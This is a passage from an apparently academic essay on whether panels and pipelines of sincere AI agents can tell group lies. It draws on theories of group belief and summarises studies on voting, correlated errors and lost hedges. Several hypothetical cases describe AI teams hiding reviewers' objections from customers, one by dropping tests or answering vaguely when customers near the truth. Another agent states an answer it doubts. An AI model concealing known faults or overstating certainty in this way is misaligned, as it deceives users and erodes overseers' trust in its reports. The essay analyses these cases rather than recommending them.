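Suppose the developer in the software panel example knows that separate votes on data leaks, old files and attackers will hide the reviewers' objections, and chooses separate votes for that reason. The developer then intends to deceive the customer, like the scheming executive. But the developer isn't a member of the panel, and the simplest description is that the developer has deceived the customer by using three honest reviewers. In the original example, the developer had no such plan.

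### The administrator who may have believed what he said

Hormio proposes a "narrative constraint" on honest group statements, with two parts. *Narrative coherence* requires that a statement not conflict with what the group has said before, what it knows, or what the relevant operative members believe, unless the group can give a coherent rationale, such as new evidence or an admission that it used to be wrong. *Narrative intention* requires the group to form its positions in good faith, from the best evidence it could reasonably get. A company fails this part if it decides before a meeting to consider only welcome evidence, or orders a consultant's report with very particular questions.

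The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency failed the coherence test when he played down climate change, because no new evidence justified contradicting the agency's own reports. Hormio rejects the excuse that he was just a bad spokesperson who misrepresented the agency by accident. The statement was a group lie "regardless of the intentions of the spokesperson", because the deception is in the conflict between his statement and what the agency knew and had already said.

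Yet Hormio also writes that a group lies intentionally when its spokesperson "knowingly" sets aside what the group knows. The two remarks are compatible if they are about different things. The administrator could sincerely think that the scientists were wrong about the climate, but as head of the agency he surely knew that he was contradicting them.

The two views lead to different verdicts if we change the example. Suppose a journalist questions a new administrator on his first morning, before he has seen any of the agency's reports. He says the same words, and they conflict with the agency's knowledge just as badly. The agency has lied if that conflict is enough, but he has only made a mistake if lying requires someone to set the knowledge aside knowingly. The second verdict is more plausible, and it fits Hormio's concession that spokespersons can misrepresent a group through ineptitude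 or misunderstanding. It also fits the narrative constraint, which gives necessary conditions for honest statements and isn't meant to define lying. A statement that fails the constraint could be bullshit or the result of confusion.

Hormio's other main example also involves knowing disregard. A fossil fuel company's scientists confirm in an internal report that climate change is real and serious. The directors read it, sincerely dismiss it for ideological reasons, and publish an advertisement saying that the science is poorly understood. Hormio argues that the scientists are the operative members on this question, so the company believes what they reported, and the directors' view is closer to a wish than a belief. The report also reached the directors through the proper channels, which matters because on Hormio's account experts' knowledge belongs to the group only if it is connected to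 the right roles and lines of communication.

In the software panel, the reviewers never communicate their overall verdict that the update is unsafe. The program receives only their nine votes, three of which are objections. That would change if each reviewer could add a comment, all three wrote that the update shouldn't go out, and the program discarded the comments because the customer's message had no room for them. The verdict would then reach the program that speaks for the panel, but not the customer. Even so, the program is only a few lines of code and can't knowingly disregard anything.

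The panel's statement could be a lie if a language model wrote it. Suppose the developer replaces the program with a fourth agent, which reads the three reviews and writes to the customer on the panel's behalf. It understands that all three reviewers think the update is unsafe, sincerely disagrees with them, and writes "the update is safe". If the reviewers are the operative members on safety, this closely matches the EPA case, and on Hormio's view it is a group lie told by a group of sincere agents. Unlike in the original software example, one agent believes the statement. The fourth agent could have avoided the lie by writing that it disagreed with the reviewers.

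### What kind of group can intend something?

Hormio's account covers organisations with an established structure, and three copies of a language model may not be such an organisation. List and Pettit's theory of group agency offers a more general test. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its environment in light of both. For example, a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some goes to the kitchen. Companies, governments and robots can all meet these conditions.

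List argues that some groups really are agents because we can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment aren't a group agent, because attributing a shared goal to them explains nothing. Workers on strike act together, but each remains a separate agent, so cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent.

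List calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic "hardware". If so, a team of AI agents could in principle be a group agent. Whether it is one depends on how the developer has organised it. The table compares a panel that exists for a single vote with a team that works together for months.

| Condition | Three copies of a model vote once | A lasting team with shared memory |
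|---|---|---|
| It represents how things are | The tally, which lasts for one answer | A common record that the agents consult and correct |
| It has goals | Each copy has instructions, but the panel has no goals of its own | A standing goal, such as keeping customers' computers working, determines what it does next |
| It acts on both | The program prints one of two lines | It chooses tests, reopens old verdicts and writes to customers |

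A single vote doesn't make the panel an agent. Anyone who knows the votes and the counting rule can predict exactly what the customer will read, and learns nothing more from being told that the panel wants to reassure its customers. Treating the tally as a belief and the counting rule as a goal would make agents of many simple devices, and List himself thinks that some of the weaker AI systems are better described as advanced tools. Each copy of the model may well be an agent, but that doesn't make the three of them one agent, any more than it does for the strikers.

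The lasting team has a much better claim. If a customer reports lost files, the team looks for the cause, corrects its record and holds back the next update, and all this is easiest to predict from the team's goal and beliefs. Such a team could have intentions that none of its members has. Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups', Jennifer Lackey*, recalls a well-known example in which each sailor in a ship's crew records the position of a different landmark, and a system works out the ship's course from the records. The crew knows the ship is heading north at 12 miles per hour, though no single sailor knows it, and the ship's safe passage into port is clearly deliberate.

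The example is about knowledge, but it suggests what a group's intention to deceive would look like. A crew that intends to reach port turns the ship back when it drifts off course. Similarly, a team that intended to deceive its customers would make corrections whenever the customers came close to learning the truth, for instance by dropping a test whose results they could read, or by answering a pointed question more vaguely. In principle, the team could do this even if each agent made only one small, honest adjustment. If the lasting team said "safe" because of an unlucky pattern of votes and made no such corrections, it would be making a mistake, even though it was capable of lying.

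List thinks an agent that can intend something is fit to be held responsible only if it can also judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, has access to the information it needs, and has control over what it does. Well-organised companies can meet these conditions. Pettit calls them "conversable", meaning we can challenge what they do and get reasons in reply. List wrote in 2021 that he wasn't claiming any AI system met the conditions. A team of current language models will readily discuss whether its message was wrong, but this counts as control only if the discussion can change the message.

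If the panel isn't responsible, List would look to the people who operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. But they may all have been careful, which would leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is fully answerable. To prevent this, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or their legal representatives, are fit to answer for what they do. In the University of Kent discussion, Wringe raised the related possibility of a concept that separates groups at fault for how they form their views from groups that have made honest mistakes, whether or not it matches our ordinary idea of lying. A developer who never checked what the reviewers thought of the panel's verdicts could be at fault in this way without anyone having lied.

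### When the statement continues after a complaint

New groups often contradict themselves because they have no settled aims yet. Hormio calls this narrative confusion and doesn't count it as lying. Hormio distinguishes lies from mistakes by how far what the group said was from what it knew, and by how often the group said it. A few false statements may be a mistake, but Hormio writes that "a repeated false message is a lie".

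The gap in the software case is wide, since all three reviewers reject the message. Repetition is harder to interpret. When a company's officials repeat a falsehood for years, they have many chances to notice it, so repetition is good evidence that they know. But a program that prints the same line for 10,000 customers is no more likely to detect the problem the last time than the first.

Repetition can make a message less misleading. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a hypothetical speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. A child might conclude that the speaker sometimes lies, or that "dog" means "probably a dog, possibly a tree". Customers who knew the panel's record might similarly learn to read "safe" as "passed the checklist", but most customers never see that record. The Volkswagen example also suggests that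 a statement can still be a lie when it no longer fools anyone.

What happens after someone points out the conflict matters more. Suppose a customer finds out that all three reviewers think the update is unsafe, and complains. If the panel was assembled for a single vote, it no longer exists. The next panel has no memory of the complaint, casts the same votes and produces the same statement, which is still a mistake. But the company running the program now knows about the conflict. If it leaves the program running, it is knowingly telling customers something that its own reviewers reject, so if anyone is lying, it is the company.

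The lasting team can receive the complaint itself. Suppose every agent reads it in the shared memory and agrees that the message is wrong. They could correct the message, but none of them does, and the program keeps printing "safe". Each agent may still be sincere, because none of them writes a line it believes is false, and a sincere agent is free to keep quiet. Yet the team now knows what it is telling customers, believes the message is false and could stop. Simion points out that a group can endorse a claim through its members' silence.

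On Marsili's definition the team is lying, and it can no longer claim that it was unaware of the statement. On Lackey's definition it depends on why the agents keep quiet. If they expect that a correction would make customers refuse the update, the team is concealing information from them, which is enough for a lie. If they keep quiet only because the correction is number 40 on their list of tasks, the team is negligent rather than lying. If the agents have no access to the text of the message, they can't stop it, and it is hardly the team's own statement any more.

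The team could also reply to the complaint by holding another vote, standing by its checklist, and recording that only one reviewer supported each objection. Hormio allows a group to depart from its members' beliefs if it gives a coherent rationale. Although this record may look like one, it explains only how the panel reached its verdict. If the reviewers still think the update will damage the customer's files, leak data or let in attackers, the panel can't offer a reason to believe the update is safe.

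## Can voting among AI agents produce such a statement?

Voting can lead a panel of honest AI agents to say something that all of them reject, but only if the system ignores their verdicts on the question as a whole. Most published systems count those verdicts, but their answers still sometimes go against most of the agents, and no agent gave some of the explanations they produce.

### Three reviewers and one release

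Suppose three agents review a software release for data loss, security and licensing. They all accept that the release is ready if and only if it passes every check. Each agent finds one fault, each under a different check.

| | No data loss? | Secure? | Properly licensed? | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
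| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A system that collects each agent's overall answer produces the statement "not ready" by three votes to none. If it also stores the reasoning the agents wrote before answering, its files contain nine verdicts on the checks, with a majority passing the release on each check. A system that holds a vote on each check produces the statement "ready". It stores the nine votes but no agent's overall verdict, because it never collected one.

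On Lackey's account, only the second system's statement is insincere. On the premise-based account, only the first system's statement is, provided the agents believe what they wrote about each check.

Wenmackers and colleagues point out that a group can easily avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises or only on the conclusion. Both systems do this, so a developer who searched the record of votes for a contradiction would find none. Someone would have to ask the agents about "ready" to learn that they object to it.

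Panels that return numbers can have the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a total of 2,900 billion euros, but the first two medians multiply to 2,756 billion. Dietrich and List note that combining the outputs of several AI agents is a problem of this kind. A forecasting system that published the three medians would give its customers figures that every expert on the panel knows can't all be right.

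### How often accurate agents would split like this

The calculation in the second section treated every judgement as a coin toss, but useful reviewers are right more often than that. Suppose the release is ready, and each agent judges each check correctly with probability *r*, independently of the other agents and of its own other judgements. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) uses this model for two premises.

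With two checks, the panel says "ready" even though most agents disagree in the same six patterns of votes as in the coin-toss calculation. In each pattern, one agent is right about both checks, with probability *r*², and each of the other two is right about one check and wrong about the other, with probability *r*(1−*r*). The total probability is therefore 6*r*⁴(1−*r*)², or 9.8 per cent when *r* is 0.8.

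With three checks, the unanimous case again has six patterns, and in each one every agent is right twice and wrong once. The chance that one of these patterns occurs is 6[*r*²(1−*r*)]³, or 0.3 per cent when *r* is 0.9. The table gives the chance that every check passes even though the agents reject the release.

| Accuracy on each check | Two checks, most agents reject | Three checks, most agents reject | Three checks, all agents reject |
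|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |

Moderately good agents split this way more often than agents that guess, because the checks on a good release pass more often. With two checks, the rate peaks at about 13 per cent when agents are right two-thirds of the time.

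The chance of unanimous rejection seems negligible when accurate agents vote on three checks, but a real release checklist is likely to have more. With ten checks and agents that are right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that every check passes and all three agents reject the release is 12.9 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy it is 3.9 per cent. This can happen because an agent rejects the release if it mistakenly finds a fault in any of the ten checks, while a check fails only if two agents make the same mistake about it.

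Adding agents can make a majority split either more or less likely. Alabert and Farré apply List's rule for very large groups to this model. When both premises are true, splits go from almost certain to almost absent as the agents' accuracy rises past 70.7 per cent (the square root of one half). By the same reasoning, the threshold is 79.4 per cent for three premises and 93.3 per cent for ten. So a large panel of agents with 90 per cent accuracy and a ten-point checklist would almost always pass a good release even though most of its members rejected it.

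In all these cases the votes on the checks are right and the agents who reject the release are wrong. So when the panel says "ready" and all three agents think otherwise, its statement is true but, on Lackey's account, insincere, like the seller's promise about his brakes in the first section. Because the statement is true, comparing it with the facts would not reveal the insincerity.

The same pattern of votes can arise when the release has a real fault that one agent finds and two miss. If agents are right 90 per cent of the time, this pattern is one-ninth as likely for a release with one fault as for a release with none. So if the two kinds of release are equally common, an operator who sees three different objections, each from only one agent, has good reason to think the release is fine.

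This gives developers an honest reason to prefer votes on the checks. With three checks and 90 per cent accuracy, voting on the checks passes 92 per cent of good releases, while voting on the answer passes 82 per cent. Voting on the checks also passes slightly more releases with one fault, 2.6 per cent compared with 1.9 per cent for voting on the answer. Alabert and Farré prove that voting on the premises is the best of the three rules they compare if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a conclusion matter equally. If shipping a faulty release is much worse than delaying a good one, another rule may be better.

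### Agents that make the same mistakes

Real agents don't err independently. In the extreme case, agents copy one another's judgements, so the majority view on every question is also each agent's view. The dilemma then can't arise, because the panel is consistent whenever each agent is.

A simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose that on each check the three agents share one verdict, right or wrong, with probability *c*, and otherwise judge separately. The unanimous split requires a lone objector on every check, so it can happen only if the agents judge separately on all three checks. Its probability is therefore (1−*c*)³ times the earlier figure. If *c* is one half, the rate for agents with 90 per cent accuracy falls from 0.3 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

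In this model *c* is also the correlation between two agents' errors, which several recent studies measure. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.96 among language models' trading signals. At that level, three voters carry as much information as 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, whereas a majority of equally accurate independent voters would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time. A release panel whose agents' errors were this correlated would produce the unanimous split about twice in ten million good releases.

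Using different models helps a little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty guesses from a single small model were typically worth about 1.08 independent guesses, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Each model's repeated guesses at a question scattered independently around that model's average, but different models' averages were off in the same direction. If reviewers' verdicts on a release were as correlated as guesses from different models, the unanimous split would be about a fifteenth as common as for independent agents.

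Yes-or-no judgements are closer to a release review. *SLMJury* (2026) tests all ten three-model panels that can be formed from the five small models that judge answers best. The best panel was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61 per cent against 89.55 per cent), because the top judges shared most of their errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four screening tasks. In the paper's model of voting, shared errors mean that adding voters cannot reduce a majority vote's error rate below a certain minimum.

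Shared errors therefore make a panel less accurate but also less likely to state what its members reject. If three agents all miss the same security hole, the panel says "ready" and each agent would say the same if asked, so the false statement is a mistake rather than a lie.

Specialisation, by contrast, can make this kind of statement more common. Developers often give agents different roles to stop them from thinking alike, but a security specialist may be too quick to see security holes. Suppose each of the three reviewers wrongly fails a good release 30 per cent of the time on its own subject and 5 per cent of the time on each of the others. The unanimous split then has a probability of 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for three generalists with the same average error rate.

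### Voting on answers

When agents vote on the answer, the winning answer has at least one supporter, so the system can't state something that every agent rejects. If there are only two possible answers, it also can't state something that most agents reject, apart from ties. With more options, an answer can win with less than half the votes.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

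Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving them the legal sources, not from consensus. This is sound advice for someone who already knows which model is best, but anyone who had to pick one blindly would still do much better with the vote, since the 15 models averaged about 75 per cent accuracy. Fifteen independent voters with that accuracy would have had a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. The actual vote achieved less than half of that gain over the average model, and correlated errors are the obvious explanation.

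*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes when voting fails. Some questions confuse agents and scatter their wrong answers, which does little harm because scattered answers rarely add up to a winning total. Other questions mislead agents towards the same wrong answer. If agents are more likely to choose that answer than the right one, adding more agents makes the vote more certain to be wrong.

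Their remedy is to let the panel give no answer unless enough agents agree. With 50 copies of a Llama model working on multiplication problems, stricter thresholds raised the share of stated answers that were correct from 61 to 88 per cent, but left more problems unanswered. A strict threshold also means that nearly all agents share the view the panel states, but it doesn't filter out an error that nearly all of them share.

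*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much disagreement a voted answer can hide. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and then debated them for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 39.1 per cent of the questions, and the dissenter was right in about a quarter of those splits.

He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority, using signs such as which agents had changed position and which had introduced new arguments. It overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly. When they used GPT-4o instead, it made 94 wrong reversals and 70 right ones. Every reversal makes the system state an answer that two of its three agents voted against, so a developer can build a system that overrides most of its members just to make it more accurate.

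### Merging the agents' reasoning

Some newer systems combine the steps in agents' reasoning as well as their answers, which brings them closer to a vote on premises. The fullest example is the system that Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, tested on law, science, medicine, stories and logic. It works as follows:

1. Four small open models each answer the question three times and write out their reasoning, which gives 12 reasoning traces.
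2. Another model breaks each trace into steps and notes which steps support which.
3. A program groups similar steps from different traces, and a model checks that they make the same claim.
4. Each step receives a weight. For a fact, this is the share of traces that state it. For an inference, it is that share multiplied by the average weight of the premises behind it. If traces give different premises for the same inference, the best-supported set counts.
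5. The system returns the answer with the greatest weight and the best-supported line of reasoning for it. It also keeps the reasoning for rival answers.

For example, an inference that appears in 8 of the 12 traces and has premises with an average weight of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.33.

The system used about four times as much computation as voting and was hardly more accurate. Over three runs of 1,619 questions, it scored 69.4 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for a majority vote and 69.5 and 70.3 per cent for two forms of debate. It corrected the vote 110 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 91 times. Nearly all the changes came when the vote was close, because an answer with few supporters usually has few traces behind its steps too. On tied votes, the system was right 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for breaking ties at random.

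Parulekar and colleagues' method would call the release in the opening example "not ready", because it chooses among the answers that the traces gave, and all three gave that one. But anyone who read its stored graph could see the dilemma. The graph would show two traces supporting each of "no data loss", "secure" and "properly licensed", and only one supporting each fault. Even the best-supported reasoning for "not ready" would rest on a fault that appears in only one trace and contradicts the other two.

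One of the real cases comes close to this. A question about US tax law depended on whether Alice was a daughter of Bob's brother or sister. Eight traces ended with the answer that the statute didn't cover her, and four with the correct answer that it did. The majority's crucial step, that Bob is Alice's uncle, appeared in three traces, while the minority's, that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, appeared in four. So the better-supported step led to the less popular answer. But the other five majority traces may have included the same step in words that the program didn't recognise as equivalent, in which case the difference comes from the merging rather than the models.

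In a medical case, the system gave the right answer but contradicted itself in its reasoning. A newborn had a defect in the abdominal wall to the right of the navel, and the question asked what a heart examination would most likely show. Seven traces chose a hole between the heart's lower chambers, and five chose a normal heart. The system overrode the majority and correctly answered "normal". However, its reasoning included a step from six traces that called the defect an omphalocele, and then concluded that it was a gastroschisis. These are different conditions, and heart defects are much more common with omphalocele. Each step had support, but the program did not check whether the steps were consistent with each other.

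Overriding the majority can also go wrong. In one logic problem, seven traces gave the correct answer, "uncertain", and five gave "true". The system chose "true" because four of those five traces had conclusions worded alike, compared with only three of the seven.

In a fourth case, about assigning three people to two tasks, the votes split five, five and two among three options. The system gave the right answer with a line of reasoning that no single trace contained in full. Two of the traces that supplied one of its steps had ended in a different answer.

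### Following one agent's path

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing agents' reasoning without counting how many agents support each step. The method arranges the reasoning as a tree, in which agents share a path until they disagree. At each fork, an auditor model reads what the agents had agreed on so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better evidence. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples in which a branch's popularity did not indicate whether it was right.

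The auditor beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the auditor found the right answer 65 per cent of the time. A majority vote gets all of these problems wrong by definition. Where the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer 97 per cent of the time. It cannot find a better branch if all the agents make the same mistake.

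Suppose the three release reviewers take their checks in the same order. Agent 1 disagrees with the others about data loss, and Agents 2 and 3 then disagree about security. Whichever branches the auditor follows, it ends at "not ready", because every complete path through the tree is one that some agent took, and no agent concluded that the release was ready. Parulekar and colleagues' graph can join steps from agents who disagree, so its explanations can follow a path that no agent took.

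*VERDICT* (2026) describes the published method most similar to the vote on checks. It builds an argument one step at a time. Three models score each proposed step, and the system accepts it if their combined confidence is high and their disagreement is low. The limit on disagreement would probably block "no data loss" if Agent 1 strongly objected. But if no proposed step passes, the system takes the one with the best balance of confidence and agreement and continues. Three disputed steps could get through this way. If the agents then judged only whether the final step follows from the earlier ones, they would all accept "so the release is ready", because it does follow.

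| System | What it states about the release | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the answer | "Not ready" | Three answers, perhaps with reasons |
| Vote on the checks | "Ready" | Nine votes, with a majority for every check |
| Parulekar and colleagues | "Not ready" | Two traces behind each pass and one behind each fault |
| Yang and colleagues | "Not ready" | A tree that shows where the agents parted |
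| *VERDICT* | "Ready", if the disputed steps get through | The scores for each step |

### Why these cases are not evidence of lying

In the newborn's case, the system answered "normal heart" although 7 of its 12 traces gave a different answer. If each trace counts as a member with its own belief, then on a simple summative account the group seems to have believed one thing and said another. But the 12 traces came from four models, and a model that answers the same question differently on different attempts may have no settled view. Parulekar and colleagues scored the answers for accuracy, and had no reason to question the models again about their beliefs.

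Even if the traces express beliefs, five of them supported the answer. None of these cases involved a unanimous rejection like that of the release. The contradiction between omphalocele and gastroschisis is also a poor candidate for a lie, since a careless writer could produce it by pasting together two doctors' notes, without disbelieving anything.

Some of these systems can also explain why they departed from the majority. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, about sharing pizzas, the auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from pizzas of different sizes and another for counting a person, Kate, who wasn't in the problem. These are reasons to think the majority's answer is wrong, so they are a better rationale, in Hormio's sense, than a record of the votes. Parulekar and colleagues' graph gives a weaker kind of reason, because it shows only how many traces support a step.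 They acknowledge this, and in their user study they labelled each step with the number of attempts that had made it, so a reader who sees "6 of 12" beside "omphalocele" knows that half of the attempts didn't include it.

A developer could look for the unanimous case directly by giving several agents a long checklist, recording each agent's verdict on every item, and then asking each one separately whether the release is ready. The calculations above suggest using specialists from different model families and testing them on releases that are actually sound.

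## Can a chain of AI agents produce such a statement?

A chain of sincere AI agents can produce a statement that one of them has found to be false, or a statement that is probably false although none of them doubts it. The customer can't tell which has happened, but only the first could plausibly count as a group lie.

### How a chain differs from a vote

In a vote, every reviewer looks at the same update, and the program that writes to the customer has all their votes. In the three-agent pipeline from the first section, only the tester sees the code. An editor condenses the tester's report, and a writer that hasn't seen the original report tells the customer whether the update is safe.

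Each agent can be honest about what it received. The writer speaks for the system, so its message is a proxy assertion. Unlike a program that counts votes, the writer normally believes what it writes, but it can use only what the other two agents chose to write down.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much a pipeline can lose this way. They ran small open models through the same steps in two versions. In the first, each stage received only the previous stage's output. In the second, it also received the original problem. In the worst case, a four-stage pipeline built on gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in the first version and 55.5 per cent in the second. The same model solved 79.5 per cent without a pipeline.

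Adding a few words to one instruction could prevent most of a pipeline's loss of accuracy. In a three-stage pipeline, one stage had to list the quantities in the problem, and the pipeline lost 36.5 percentage points of accuracy. When Bu and colleagues told that stage to list the relationships between the quantities too, the loss fell to 7.0 points. The stage followed its instructions exactly both times. Giving wrong answers doesn't make these pipelines liars, because no agent in them disbelieved the answers.

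### Doubts that disappear on the way

Suppose an update has 14 components, and each of 14 agents in a chain checks one. The first agent is 95 per cent sure that the installer is safe, and writes "the installer is safe". The second reads this, is 95 per cent sure that the next component is safe, and writes that both are safe. The last agent writes "the update is safe".

If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that all 14 components are safe is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent. With 13 components it would be 51 per cent, and with 30 it would be 21 per cent. If the agents tended to be right or wrong together, the chance for 14 components could be as high as 95 per cent, and if their mistakes never coincided, it could be as low as 30 per cent.

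At 49 per cent, the chain seems to narrowly fail Marsili's graded test, because its statement is slightly more likely to be false than true. But it is hard to find anything in the system that is 49 per cent confident. All the agents except the last have a view about only part of the update. The first agent, if asked about the whole update, would say that it has only looked at the installer. The last agent takes the first 13 components as settled, so it is about 95 per cent sure of the whole.

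The 49 per cent is what the system ought to conclude from its agents' separate opinions, but not necessarily what the system thinks. A historian can believe every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, so if she announced that it contained none, she would be saying something she thought false. She can think it false because she knows about all the sentences and about her own fallibility, whereas no agent in the chain has the equivalent knowledge.

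None of the main theories of group belief implies that the chain believes the update is unsafe. The only agent with an opinion on the whole update thinks it is safe, each component was approved by the agent responsible for it, and the chain acts as if the update were safe. So the message is a badly overconfident mistake rather than a lie. Making the chain longer doesn't change this. At 30 components the statement is very probably false, but still no agent thinks it is.

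If the agents passed on a running probability with their findings (95 per cent, then 90, then 86 and so on), the last agent would know that the chance was 49 per cent and could no longer sincerely write "the update is safe".

### Do AI agents really drop their doubts?

Chains of AI agents often produce such statements, partly because of how one agent has to hand its work to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a handover usually has room for only one search query, one answer or one choice of tool, so an agent that barely preferred its choice hands over the same thing as an agent that was certain. Every model they tested was less overconfident about earlier work when it also received a signal of how uncertain that work was. *LProp* (2026) describes the same problem in later steps, which treat a tentative judgement as a reliable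 premise and so miss the chance to check it.

Doubts can also disappear when there is enough room to keep them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. One report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for something on an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Most of the models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. The effect grew when the medical sentences were paraphrased repeatedly. One Claude model had made 20 per cent of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Asking the models to preserve the original certainty helped but didn't solve the problem.

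Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news story about library renovations through a chain of 100 AI agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. On average, about nine of the story's 26 details survived. Half of the hedges were gone after a single relay, but the claims they had qualified often remained.

A second experiment started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain. The tentative texts became more assertive and the assertive ones less so, and after 100 relays all ten had nearly the same moderately confident tone. Relaying therefore doesn't always inflate certainty, but the last agent in a chain can still infer almost nothing from the tone of the text it receives about how sure anyone was at the start.

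In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) found much less damage. Each agent had to pass on a complete work brief containing 12 facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. After six relays, a strong model kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts, whatever format it used, and a very small model kept between 61 and 82 per cent. The instruction probably explains much of the difference from the library story, since Zeng's agents had to pass on everything and Ghafouri and Ferrara's had to choose. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), an earlier study of repeated translation, found that tighter instructions reduced distortion. But Zeng tested plain facts, and a model that copies a deadline perfectly might still turn "probably safe" into "safe".

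A chain also cannot rely on later agents to correct earlier errors. When Zeng replaced a name in the small model's messages with a wrong one, the wrong name survived the next three relays in 83 to 100 per cent of chains. The agents were not at fault, because nothing in the messages could have revealed the error. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that did have a chance to notice errors, in debates and in attempts to correct their own work. Even when a model rejected what it had received, it failed to supply the right answer 53 to 94 per cent of the time.

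Sometimes the first agent leaves its doubt out of its own report, before any handover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An agent that does this in a pipeline may not be sincere. If the first of the 14 agents thought the installer was as likely to be dangerous as safe, but wrote "the installer is safe" anyway, the fault would be in its report, not in the chain.

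### A finding that nobody reads

Suppose the update in the three-agent pipeline passes all 200 tests, but the tester sees in the code that it erases old backups, which no test checks for. The tester enters the test results in a form for the editor. It also writes notes explaining why the update is unsafe, and saves them in a shared folder. The editor receives only the form and condenses it to "200 of 200 tests passed". The writer then tells the customer that the update is safe.

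All three agents are sincere. The tester filled in the form correctly and recorded what it had found, and the other two believe what they wrote. But this time the system explicitly contains the judgement that the message is false, so nobody has to calculate it.

The theories that disagree about the tobacco board mostly agree here. Two of the three agents think the update is safe, on the same evidence. If all three agents' opinions count, the group believes its message on a simple summative account, on the premise-based account and on Lackey's. If only the tester is an operative member on questions of safety, all three accounts imply that the group thinks the update is unsafe, and the message is insincere. There is a good case for counting only the tester, because the editor and the writer have no evidence of their own and their job is to put someone else's results into words.

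The joint acceptance account has trouble with pipelines, because agents that only read the previous agent's output can't openly commit themselves to each other. On this account, the group has no view, and so can't lie, unless the agents agreed on something before they started.

On Hormio's account, the tester's finding belongs to the group only if it is passed along the right lines of communication, and it is not clear that a folder is one of them. People have the same doubt about companies. If an engineer describes a fault in a logbook that nobody opens, people may say that the company had the information, but they will hesitate to say that it knew about the fault.

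The record also matters because it may outlast the agent that wrote it. Many systems start an agent for one step and shut it down afterwards, so by the time the writer begins, there may be no running agent that thinks the update is unsafe. What the group believes then depends largely on what the system does with the notes.

| What happens to the tester's notes | Does the group disbelieve its message? |
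|---|---|
| The system deletes them when the tester finishes | No, because nothing in the system can use them |
| They stay in a folder that the writer could open but has no instruction to check | Doubtful |
| The writer's instructions tell it to check the folder, and it doesn't | Yes on Hormio's account, because the line of communication exists |
| Another agent reads them and keeps the update off the operator's own computers | Yes, on any account that judges a group's beliefs by what it does |

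The second row is the ordinary case, and access to the file isn't enough there. Ball's organisation can believe its forgotten policy because the staff would look it up when they needed it. In the pipeline, the system doesn't consult the file even when a customer asks the question it answers, so the file doesn't work like a memory.

The last row is the strongest case for a group lie in this section. The system protects its own operator's backups because it has found that the update erases them, but it tells the customer that the update is safe. To predict what the system would do next, we would have to assume that it took the danger seriously. Yet the agent that wrote the message believes it, and no agent has reported anything it rejects. The message is a lie by Marsili's definition, but only a mistake if a liar has to be aware of saying something false.

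### What happens to warnings in practice

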